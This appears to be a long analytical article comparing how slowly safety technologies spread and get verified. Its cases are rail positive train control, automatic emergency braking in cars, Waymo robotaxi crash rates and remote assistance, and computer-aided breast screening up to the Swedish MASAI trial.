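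GAO warned that the railways would have difficulty meeting the 2015 deadline. In October 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. Amtrak and the largest freight railways could qualify by having PTC in operation, or in approved trials on trains in regular service, on most of the track that needed it. The U.S. Department of Transportation explained that other railways needed such trials on only one section. At the end of 2018, only four railways reported that they had finished.

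We can roughly estimate how many deaths the extension led to. The Board's list included 298 deaths in May 2015 and 305 by the end. Unless the Board revised the earlier entries, seven people died in preventable accidents after May 2015, three of them in the derailment near Seattle, on a new route that had opened without PTC.

The 1969 collision happened on the 6.3-mile New Canaan Branch. PTC covered that branch by late 2020, according to the MTA, New York's transport authority.

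### The economic case against the mandate

The regulator doubted that the law was worth its cost. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2012) says that the agency had supported the technology for years but had repeatedly cautioned against an immediate mandate. The agency estimated the safety benefits over 20 years at $674 million at a 3 per cent discount rate, or $440 million at 7 per cent, and GAO reported these figures to Congress. Discounting gives less weight to later benefits because money available now could earn a return. The $674 million equals a steady benefit of about $45 million a year.

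The economist Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, put the cost of the mandate at $12.5 billion (Ellig), about 19 times the larger benefit estimate. The Board's count averages about six deaths a year, or 122 over 20 years. Even if PTC prevented all of them, railways would be spending about $100 million per death avoided. Fewer injuries and less damage would offset some of that, but not nearly enough to justify the cost. If the regulator had valued lives and injuries three times as highly, the cost would still have been about six times the benefit.

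This is a strong argument because the money had other uses. Far more people die each year where roads cross railways than in the accidents PTC prevents, and $12.5 billion would have paid for many bridges and barriers. In an analysis filed by the railways' trade association, the consultancy Oliver Wyman said that PTC could leave less money for other safety technologies (Progressive Railroading, 2010).

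The balance of costs and benefits might improve if PTC also helped railways run more trains or save fuel. GAO thought it might bring such benefits in future, while Oliver Wyman expected nothing substantial. The association had an interest in Oliver Wyman's answer, because large business benefits would have weakened its complaint about cost. The Mercatus Center challenged those who expected business benefits by asking why railways would need a law to make them install PTC if it made them money.

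### The Board's reply

The Board based its case on preventable deaths rather than on these figures. At a ceremony near Darien in August 2019, Homendy told the railways "no more extensions, no more excuses, and no more delays", as METRO Magazine reported. She argued that investigators had known for half a century how to prevent these crashes, yet people were still dying in them.

Two other arguments support the Board. First, past averages are a poor guide to rare disasters, and a passenger train that hit tank cars full of chlorine in a city could kill more people than all 154 accidents together. Second, passengers can't protect themselves from a driver who misses a signal, which is a reason to spend more on their safety than on that of people who choose a risk. But these arguments have to make up a nineteenfold gap. The first would be enough only if a disaster on that scale were likely within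 a couple of decades. The second depends on a judgement about fairness, which can't be settled by counting accidents.

The economists had the stronger argument about the law as Congress wrote it. A narrower law might have passed their cost-benefit test, for example one that began with the busiest passenger lines and used cheaper equipment elsewhere. Ellig found no analysis of alternatives in the hearings and committee reports. But the cost-benefit argument did not excuse missing the deadline once the law was in force.

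### What the system still does not prevent

PTC does nothing about a car stuck on a crossing, a person walking on the track or a broken rail. It could not have prevented the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, which began with an overheated wheel bearing. It generally doesn't stop collisions in yards and stations, where drivers run trains by sight at low speed. Well under half of the American network is required to have it.

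The regulator certified that each system met the technical requirements, and the Board closed three of its recommendations in January 2021. Confirming that PTC works in service takes longer. The 154 accidents on the Board's list happened at a rate of about three a year, and at that rate a year without one would happen by chance only 5 per cent of the time. But after May 2015 the list grew by only about one a year, so it would take about three years without an accident to be equally convincing. Metro-North, a commuter railway north of New York, ran more than 151,500 passenger trains under full PTC between August 2019 and November 2020. Judging the system from those journeys would also require knowing how often it failed or braked without cause.

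### Waiting for old cars to wear out

The railways fitted PTC to locomotives and lines they already had, but car safety rules normally apply only to new vehicles. A car safety feature therefore spreads only as fast as owners replace their cars. In *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research body funded by insurers, combined registration records with data on which models had each feature, then projected the trends forward.

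| Feature | First model year | Required on new cars | On 95% of registered vehicles | Years from first to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | September 2011 | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | May 2018 | 2040 | 38 |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | No | 2045 | 40 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | September 2029 | 2045 | 39 |
| Rear automatic emergency braking | 2013 | No | 2050 | 37 |

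Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Its date is based partly on cars that offered it only as an option, because the institute could not estimate how many buyers chose it.

Even after a feature becomes compulsory, it takes another 22 or 23 years to reach 95 per cent of vehicles. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The National Safety Council puts the average age of American passenger vehicles at 12.8 years. If ages were spread evenly from zero to twice that, 95 per cent of vehicles would be under about 24 years old.

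The forecasts have been fairly stable. F&I and Showroom's *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* (2018) reported an earlier institute projection that also had automatic braking reaching 95 per cent in 2045. In its 2025 update, which the National Safety Council reports, the institute expects front automatic braking on 55 per cent of vehicles and rear cameras on 78 per cent by 2029.

### Automatic emergency braking from 2006 to the 2050s

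Front automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. It first appeared on cars of model year 2006. By 2015 it was standard on 6 per cent of new models and optional on another 33 per cent, but only about 4 per cent of cars on the road were models that offered it. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised regulators and insurers that they would fit it to nearly all their new light vehicles, and they had done so by August 2023, according to Automotive World's *IIHS*. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that the heaviest pickups and vans covered by the promise now have it too.

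In 2023, nearly every new car had automatic emergency braking (AEB), but only about 28 per cent of registered vehicles did. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, credits AEB with halving rear-end crashes. His fleet-wide estimate assumes that 32.4 per cent of vehicles have it. If those vehicles are driven like the rest, AEB is preventing about 16 per cent of rear-end crashes. If 95 per cent of vehicles had it, it would prevent nearly half.

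The forecast counts any car with automatic emergency braking, however well the system works. To keep their promise, carmakers needed a system that slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The federal rule of May 2024 is much stricter. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a car must avoid hitting the vehicle in front at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, about sixty times the average number of people killed each year in the train accidents the Board counted.

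In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 (FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*). If carmakers wait for the deadline and cars last as long as they do now, the stricter version will reach 95 per cent of vehicles in about 2053. Every later stage would also come two years later, so the delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths on NHTSA's estimate, spread over decades.

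NHTSA says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and doubts that all new cars could comply by 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. The group also finds it odd that the same department is hurrying driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking, onto the roads. False braking is a danger, at least on trucks. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes a federal investigation of Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked for no reason, in some cases stopping completely in a traffic lane.

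### Where the years went

Both delays can be divided into five stages, though the stages overlap.

| Stage | Positive train control | Front automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Simple train stops before 1969, satellite-based systems decades later | First sold in model year 2006 |
| Proof | In service on some lines before 2008 | Enough evidence by 2016 for 20 carmakers to commit to it |
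| Mandate | Law in October 2008, final rule in January 2010 | Law in 2021, rule in 2024, deadline 2029 or 2031 |
| Installation | Complete in December 2020 | 95% of vehicles in 2045 |
| Verification | Certified by December 2020, then accident records | Crash and insurance data since the first cars |

Train control took 51 years from the Darien collision to completion, with 39 years passing before there was a law and 12 more spent on installation. An earlier law could have given rail passengers this protection decades sooner. For automatic braking, 22 of the 39 years come after carmakers had fitted it to nearly all new light vehicles. A law requiring it on every new vehicle in 2006 would have brought forward the date when 95 per cent of vehicles have it to about 2028, but many of those vehicles would have had the earliest and weakest versions. French officials had a similar worry about early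 ground-proximity warnings.

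## Self-driving cars

Automatic braking spreads only as owners replace their cars, but a robotaxi company can change the software on every car it owns within days. By November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had installed new software on its whole fleet to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later, Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the safety regulator NHTSA is investigating whether the fix worked. Most of the time it takes to fix a robotaxi goes into finding out whether the fix works.

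### Software, remote agents and fallback manoeuvres

The car industry describes automation by levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, without anyone supervising it from the driver's seat. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Level 2 has its own dangers, because watching a machine is tiring and many drivers trust it too much.

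Results for one level of automation don't apply to the other. Cummings told Physics Today that her team had driven several hands-free cars towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph, a couple of hundred times in all, and that one system on the market could not reliably detect it. This is a serious finding about a Level 2 product, but it is not evidence about robotaxis, which have different sensors and software.

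A robotaxi's onboard software steers and brakes the car. Many times a second, it combines sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path.

When the software can't interpret something, such as a lane blocked by a removal van, it can send a request for help to a remote agent. Waymo says this gives the car more information about its surroundings in difficult or uncommon situations. The agent might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round, and the software carries out the manoeuvre.

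The last resort is a fallback manoeuvre. If a sensor fails or no answer comes, the car should put itself in a safe state, usually by pulling over, or by stopping in its lane if it can't. Unlike a drone, a car can stop without falling. But a stopped car can block the road, and pulling over is dangerous if the software has wrongly identified what just happened.

### Where robotaxis run

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and later in Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than a third of them in the previous six months. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week.

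Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxi services in the United States, and Baidu and other companies run them in China. American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless miles, so researchers can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The good results below therefore apply only to Waymo.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

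Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. It takes the human figures from police reports and official mileage estimates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

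| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 predicted by the benchmark, a reduction of about 82 per cent. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 per cent. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

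Waymo had three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. This is a reduction of 95 per cent, with an interval of about 85 to 99 per cent. The count depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get one in time, so the true number could be higher.

The benefit varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected. They were in seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction was only 48 per cent for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind. Some of these crashes may also happen because a robotaxi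 brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it.

The percentages for single cities depend heavily on the benchmark, because Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. It is also easy to use the wrong kind of benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, which counts crashes and not the vehicles in them. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with that baseline makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

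Waymo's researchers did this work, which is a reason for caution, although the company publishes the crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Their newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. It also found the largest reduction at intersections.

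The best independent check is the IIHS study of July 2026. IIHS started with the crash reports that all the companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance in the count of 64, the reduction could be from about 59 to 75 per cent. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

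In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent, and in Austin, where the data covered few miles, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. The San Francisco result is not directly comparable with Waymo's 90 per cent, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and its data stopped at 2024. Waymo also gave extra weight to busy streets, which may explain part of the gap.

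Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a comparison over 25.3 million miles. Human Progress quotes counts of nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 expected from human drivers. With only two injury claims, both still open at the time, the reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 per cent. The study also compared Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, many of which have automatic braking and other aids. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than this group, so its advantage is unlikely to come mainly from using newer cars. But liability claims mostly leave out crashes that another driver caused, so they cover fewer kinds of crash than the crash counts do.

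*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It uses crashes from every driverless operator that reported to NHTSA. This method can't show whether an operator's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do, but its results on intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's.

All these comparisons apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, so the results can't resolve the doubts about bad weather that led Cummings to rate self-driving cars at level 6 in 2021.

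### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's present fleet does it in about 16 months.

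Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026. The company does not publish deaths separately from serious injuries. If none of its three serious crashes was fatal, its mileage rules out rates above about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is roughly the national death rate. If all three were fatal, the upper limit is about 2.9. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistical test of deaths. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads.

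How much more driving Waymo needs to show that its cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers depends on how safe the cars really are. If their true rate is 80 per cent below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have an 87 per cent chance of having had two deaths or fewer after about 580 million miles. That would be enough to show that they beat the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that a true rate only 20 per cent lower would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate, or about 24 years at Waymo's present pace. The paper objects that the underlying statistics are inaccurate when crashes are few, but a small improvement would still take much more driving to demonstrate than a large one.

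A stricter benchmark would also take longer to meet. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Removing the deaths in those crashes, without adjusting the mileage, leaves about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 470 million miles without a death to show that they match that rate.

These calculations treat Waymo's cars as one unchanging system, but the company keeps replacing the software. A version in service for two months covers about 35 million miles. Human drivers would have about 130 injury crashes over that distance, so it is enough to detect a large change in injuries, but it is far too little to detect a change in deaths.

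Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. If the simulated drivers behave like real ones, this supports the view that the cars will prevent deaths.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

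On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision. The car began to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said one reason was that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled its cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

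Hitting a pedestrian was the best-known hazard in the field, but the car's makers had apparently not prepared it to recognise a person trapped underneath. Their mitigation for ordinary collisions was to have the car move out of traffic, and in this case that movement caused much of the harm. Alauda had likewise planned for a lost signal but not for an unresponsive kill switch.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after reports that Waymo's cars were breaking this rule. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

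The cars had often slowed or stopped before passing the bus, which suggests that the software had detected something and then responded wrongly. Cummings (2024) argues in *AI Deployment Lessons Learned* that automation replaces "human errors in operation" with "human errors in coding". The error in Waymo's software was on more than 3,000 cars, so it could endanger children at many more stops than one driver's misjudgment could.

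Waymo filed a recall in December 2025, after it had installed the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo said in response that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

More than half of the incidents could have followed the fix even if the rate per mile had fallen a little, because by early November 2026 Waymo had driven at least as many miles since the fix as before it. To measure the fix's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it. But even a few violations after November 2025 show that the new software did not remove the fault.

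The failure mode was known, since every learner driver is taught to stop for school buses, and Waymo had installed a fix that did not fully work. A more certain fix was available. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu, reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking children up or taking them home.

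### Blackouts, ambulances and closed roads

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco brought Waymo's cars to a halt and caused gridlock. According to Cummings, the cars were waiting to hear from their remote operators. Power cuts are a familiar hazard, and drivers usually treat an unlit traffic signal as a stop sign. Waymo's mitigation was its remote operators, but they could not cope when so many cars needed them at once.

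A stopped car can cause harm without crashing. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (thevergetoday, 2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the crash data that companies send to NHTSA, so Waymo's low injury rate doesn't measure how common they are. Blocking emergency vehicles was an obvious hazard to plan for, but any measures Waymo had in place did not clear the road promptly in this case.

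Road works were also a known difficulty. According to Albeu, Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 because its cars could enter closed construction zones, and in November California barred the cars from the state's freeways after they drove into closed sections. If that account is right, the June fix either did not cover freeways or did not work well enough. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so its good results could not have revealed the problem in advance.

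A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 is harder to judge. A child came out from behind a parked car near a school. A Waymo braked sharply but still hit the child, causing minor injuries. The hazard was known, and the mitigation, automatic braking, reduced the harm. NHTSA is still investigating. The most important question is whether the car should have been going more slowly so close to a school, where children often appear without warning.

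### Five lessons from military drones

Cummings thinks robotaxi companies are repeating many of the mistakes the US military made with its early drones. Her five lessons don't all apply equally to cars.

Robotaxi companies rely on mobile phone networks to connect remote agents to their cars, and these networks can be slow or patchy. Axios describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red. Cummings suggests moving Waymo's agents closer than the Philippines, but that would reduce the delay only a little. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 0.11 seconds to travel from San Francisco to Manila and back, during which a car at 30 mph moves 1.5 metres. The mobile network, the video compression and the agent's thinking time probably add much more. A better protection is for the car to check the light with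 its own cameras and reject an instruction to cross on red.

Cummings compares the drones' confusing workstation controls to the video game controllers used to operate autonomous shuttle buses. She says these controllers can cause mode confusion and contributed to a recent crash in Orlando. This is a fair warning to shuttle companies, but it is weak evidence about Waymo, whose agents mainly respond to queries from the car's software.

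A remote agent, like a drone pilot, can be bored for hours and then overwhelmed. In one of Cummings's experiments, people drove in a simulator for four hours, and their brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average. Agents who only wait until a car needs help may lose concentration even sooner.

The San Francisco power cut is the clearest example of overload, and some invented figures show how quickly it can happen. If 1,000 cars each request help once every five hours and each answer takes a minute, three or four agents are busy on average, so a team of 20 has plenty to spare. If a blackout then makes each moving car request help every ten minutes, the 20 agents can answer 20 requests a minute, enough for only 200 moving cars. The queue grows until about 200 cars are moving and nearly 800 are standing still. Hiring enough agents for such a day would be expensive, so the better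 fix is software that can handle a junction without working traffic lights on its own.

US regulations set no qualifications for remote operators of self-driving cars. Waymo told Axios that its agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence and that it retrains them every six months. A licence shows that someone can drive, but agents must judge an American street from a video, often in an unusual situation. The Army's experience suggests that a short, specialised course can be enough when the machine does the steering. Companies could show that their training is enough by publishing how often agents give wrong answers in tests.

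**Contingency plans.** Robotaxis' fallback manoeuvres can go wrong, just as drones' lost-link responses can. After the Cruise collision, the car wrongly pulled over with a person under it, and during the power cut, cars wrongly waited for an answer while hundreds of others were waiting too. Testers should therefore try the fallback after a collision, with the network down, and on many cars at once. The lesson from drones seems to apply to robotaxis almost unchanged.

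### Do remote agents advise or drive?

Waymo responds to the comparison with drones by saying that its agents give the car information and the car drives itself. It also says that remote assistance has helped it expand safely and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry best practice. Cummings answers that there is "no such thing as truly self-driving cars" today, because all of them have remote operators "babysitting them".

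The company is right that a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian without human input. This is an important difference from the Predator, whose pilots' late corrections went straight to the aircraft's controls. The preprogrammed Global Hawk is a closer military equivalent. Waymo's crash rates also include any crashes that its agents helped to cause, so their mistakes cannot be leading to large numbers of injuries.

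But advice can be dangerous if the car follows it without checking, as the red light case shows. And a fleet that can't continue without advice depends on its agents even if they never steer the cars. Cummings's arguments about workload and contingency plans are therefore stronger than those about latency and controls.

Better data could settle much of this disagreement. Waymo's public figures cover crashes but not how often its cars request help, how long they wait for it, or how often they reject an agent's instruction. NHTSA already requires companies to report crashes, and it could also require this data and the mileage that IIHS wants every operator to publish.

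## Computer-aided breast screening

A cancer screening programme takes much longer to discover its mistakes than Waymo, which can learn within months how often its cars crash. A cancer that radiologists miss today may cause no symptoms for a year or more. US regulators approved the first software for reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, in 1998, but the main result of the first randomised trial of its modern form was not published until January 2026.

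In screening, radiologists clear most women and recall the others for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear. In the large American studies described below, about 5 in 1,000 women had cancer, so almost all the mammograms came from women without cancer.

### The approval of 1998

The first system was ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998), a laser scanned the film and a computer searched the digital image for possible signs of cancer. In this method, called computer-aided detection (CAD), the radiologist first read the mammogram in the usual way, then switched on the computer's marks and looked again at those places. The approval statement in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database gives ImageChecker's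 purpose as reducing oversights, meaning suspicious areas that a radiologist fails to notice.

The manufacturer had run studies with more than 40,000 mammograms, and FDA announced that the device raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. The agency's outside advisers had endorsed it unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

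*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) reports a test of a computer-aided detection system on 427 old mammograms from women whose cancers were found only at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms had already shown enough to justify a recall. The software marked the cancer on 89 of the 115, or 77 per cent.

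That percentage may explain the FDA's figure of 88. The agency estimated that radiologists missed 20 cancers in 100, half of them through oversight. If the software marks 77 per cent of those ten overlooked cancers, and radiologists act on every correct mark, the detection rate rises from 80 to 87.7 per cent. But a mark helps only if the radiologist believes it, and a test on stored images can't show how often radiologists do.

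Old images also make reading mammograms look easier than it is. In another study of missed cancers, *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms taken before a cancer diagnosis and wanted more tests in 313 cases, or 83 per cent. In ordinary American screening, radiologists recall about 9 per cent of women for more tests.

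### Medicare starts to pay

FDA approval allows a company to sell a device, but insurers decide whether to pay for it. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) explained that insurers often wanted to know how a technology affected patients, which could be a far stricter test. According to DOTmed's *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for CAD after pressure from Congress, although the evidence was mixed.

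By March 2003 Medicare was paying an extra $19.13 for each mammogram read with CAD. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) splits this into $15.82 for the equipment and $3.31 for the radiologist's work. A clinic that read 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year this way would have received about $158,000 for the equipment, whether or not CAD's marks changed any diagnosis.

Clinics used CAD on about 5 per cent of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2001, about 27 per cent in 2003 and 74 per cent in 2008.

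### No gain in ordinary clinics

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics introduced computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare results before and after. Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The clinics detected 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after.

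The National Cancer Institute reported the researchers' estimate that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women had a false recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy. If the rise in sensitivity was due to chance, this ratio overstates the benefit of CAD, because CAD led to no additional diagnoses.

The study was limited because only 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer, and the radiologists were still getting used to an early, film-based version. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a competing study by the radiologist Gromet, who found that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls.

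*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) dealt with most of these objections. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it, while specificity was 91.6 per cent with CAD and 91.4 per cent without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to the results.

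The gap in sensitivity could be chance, but the study is large enough to limit how much CAD could have helped. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval corresponds to a gain of about one percentage point, compared with the eight points announced in 1998. That limit depends on the researchers' adjustments being adequate, because mammograms were not assigned to CAD at random and radiologists may have used it more on difficult ones.

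Lehman and colleagues put the cost of computer-aided detection at over $400 million a year. By 2012, clinics in their research network were using it on 83 per cent of screening mammograms.

### False marks and trust in the marks

The older software produced far too many marks. According to Lehman and colleagues, CAD would at best help a radiologist find one more cancer in every 1,000 women screened, but would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images. If the radiologist wrongly believed just one false mark in 100, there would be 20 to 40 needless recalls for each extra cancer found. A radiologist who learns to dismiss the marks can also easily dismiss one that correctly identifies a cancer.

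Some radiologists seem to have had the opposite problem and relied on the marks too much. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers were less likely to call a visible abnormality suspicious if CAD had not marked it. Their own data fit this finding. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without it, so they missed about 17 cancers in 100 with CAD and about 10 without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup, and another large experiment found that the marks had no effect on readers.

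The safeguard against over-reliance was an instruction, part of the approval since 1998, to read the mammogram before switching on the marks. But it depended on busy radiologists following it thousands of times a year, and clinic records like those in these studies don't show whether they did.

### Replacing the second reader

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological* notes that a shortage of specialists makes this hard to sustain in several countries, so software that could replace one of the two would be valuable even if it found no more cancers.

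*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports an English trial of the older software in 31,057 women. The trial compared one radiologist using computer-aided detection (CAD) with two radiologists, and most mammograms were read both ways. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with CAD found 198. The single reader with CAD recalled 3.9 per cent of women, compared with 3.4 per cent for the pair.

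This is better than the American results would suggest, possibly because readers in a trial use the marks more carefully than readers in a busy clinic. So the older software may have been able to help under conditions that American clinics did not reproduce.

### How the MASAI trial worked

Older programs marked particular features that doctors associate with cancer. Newer ones use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from large numbers of images what cancers look like. They can also give the whole examination a score.

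The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used a deep-learning program called Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the program's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without the program.

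*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 44 per cent fewer readings in the software group. If examinations usually have two readings each, the software group averaged about 1.12, so roughly 12 examinations in 100 had a second reader.

The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The detection rates below come from the panel's paper, and the group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and a doctor diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

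| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
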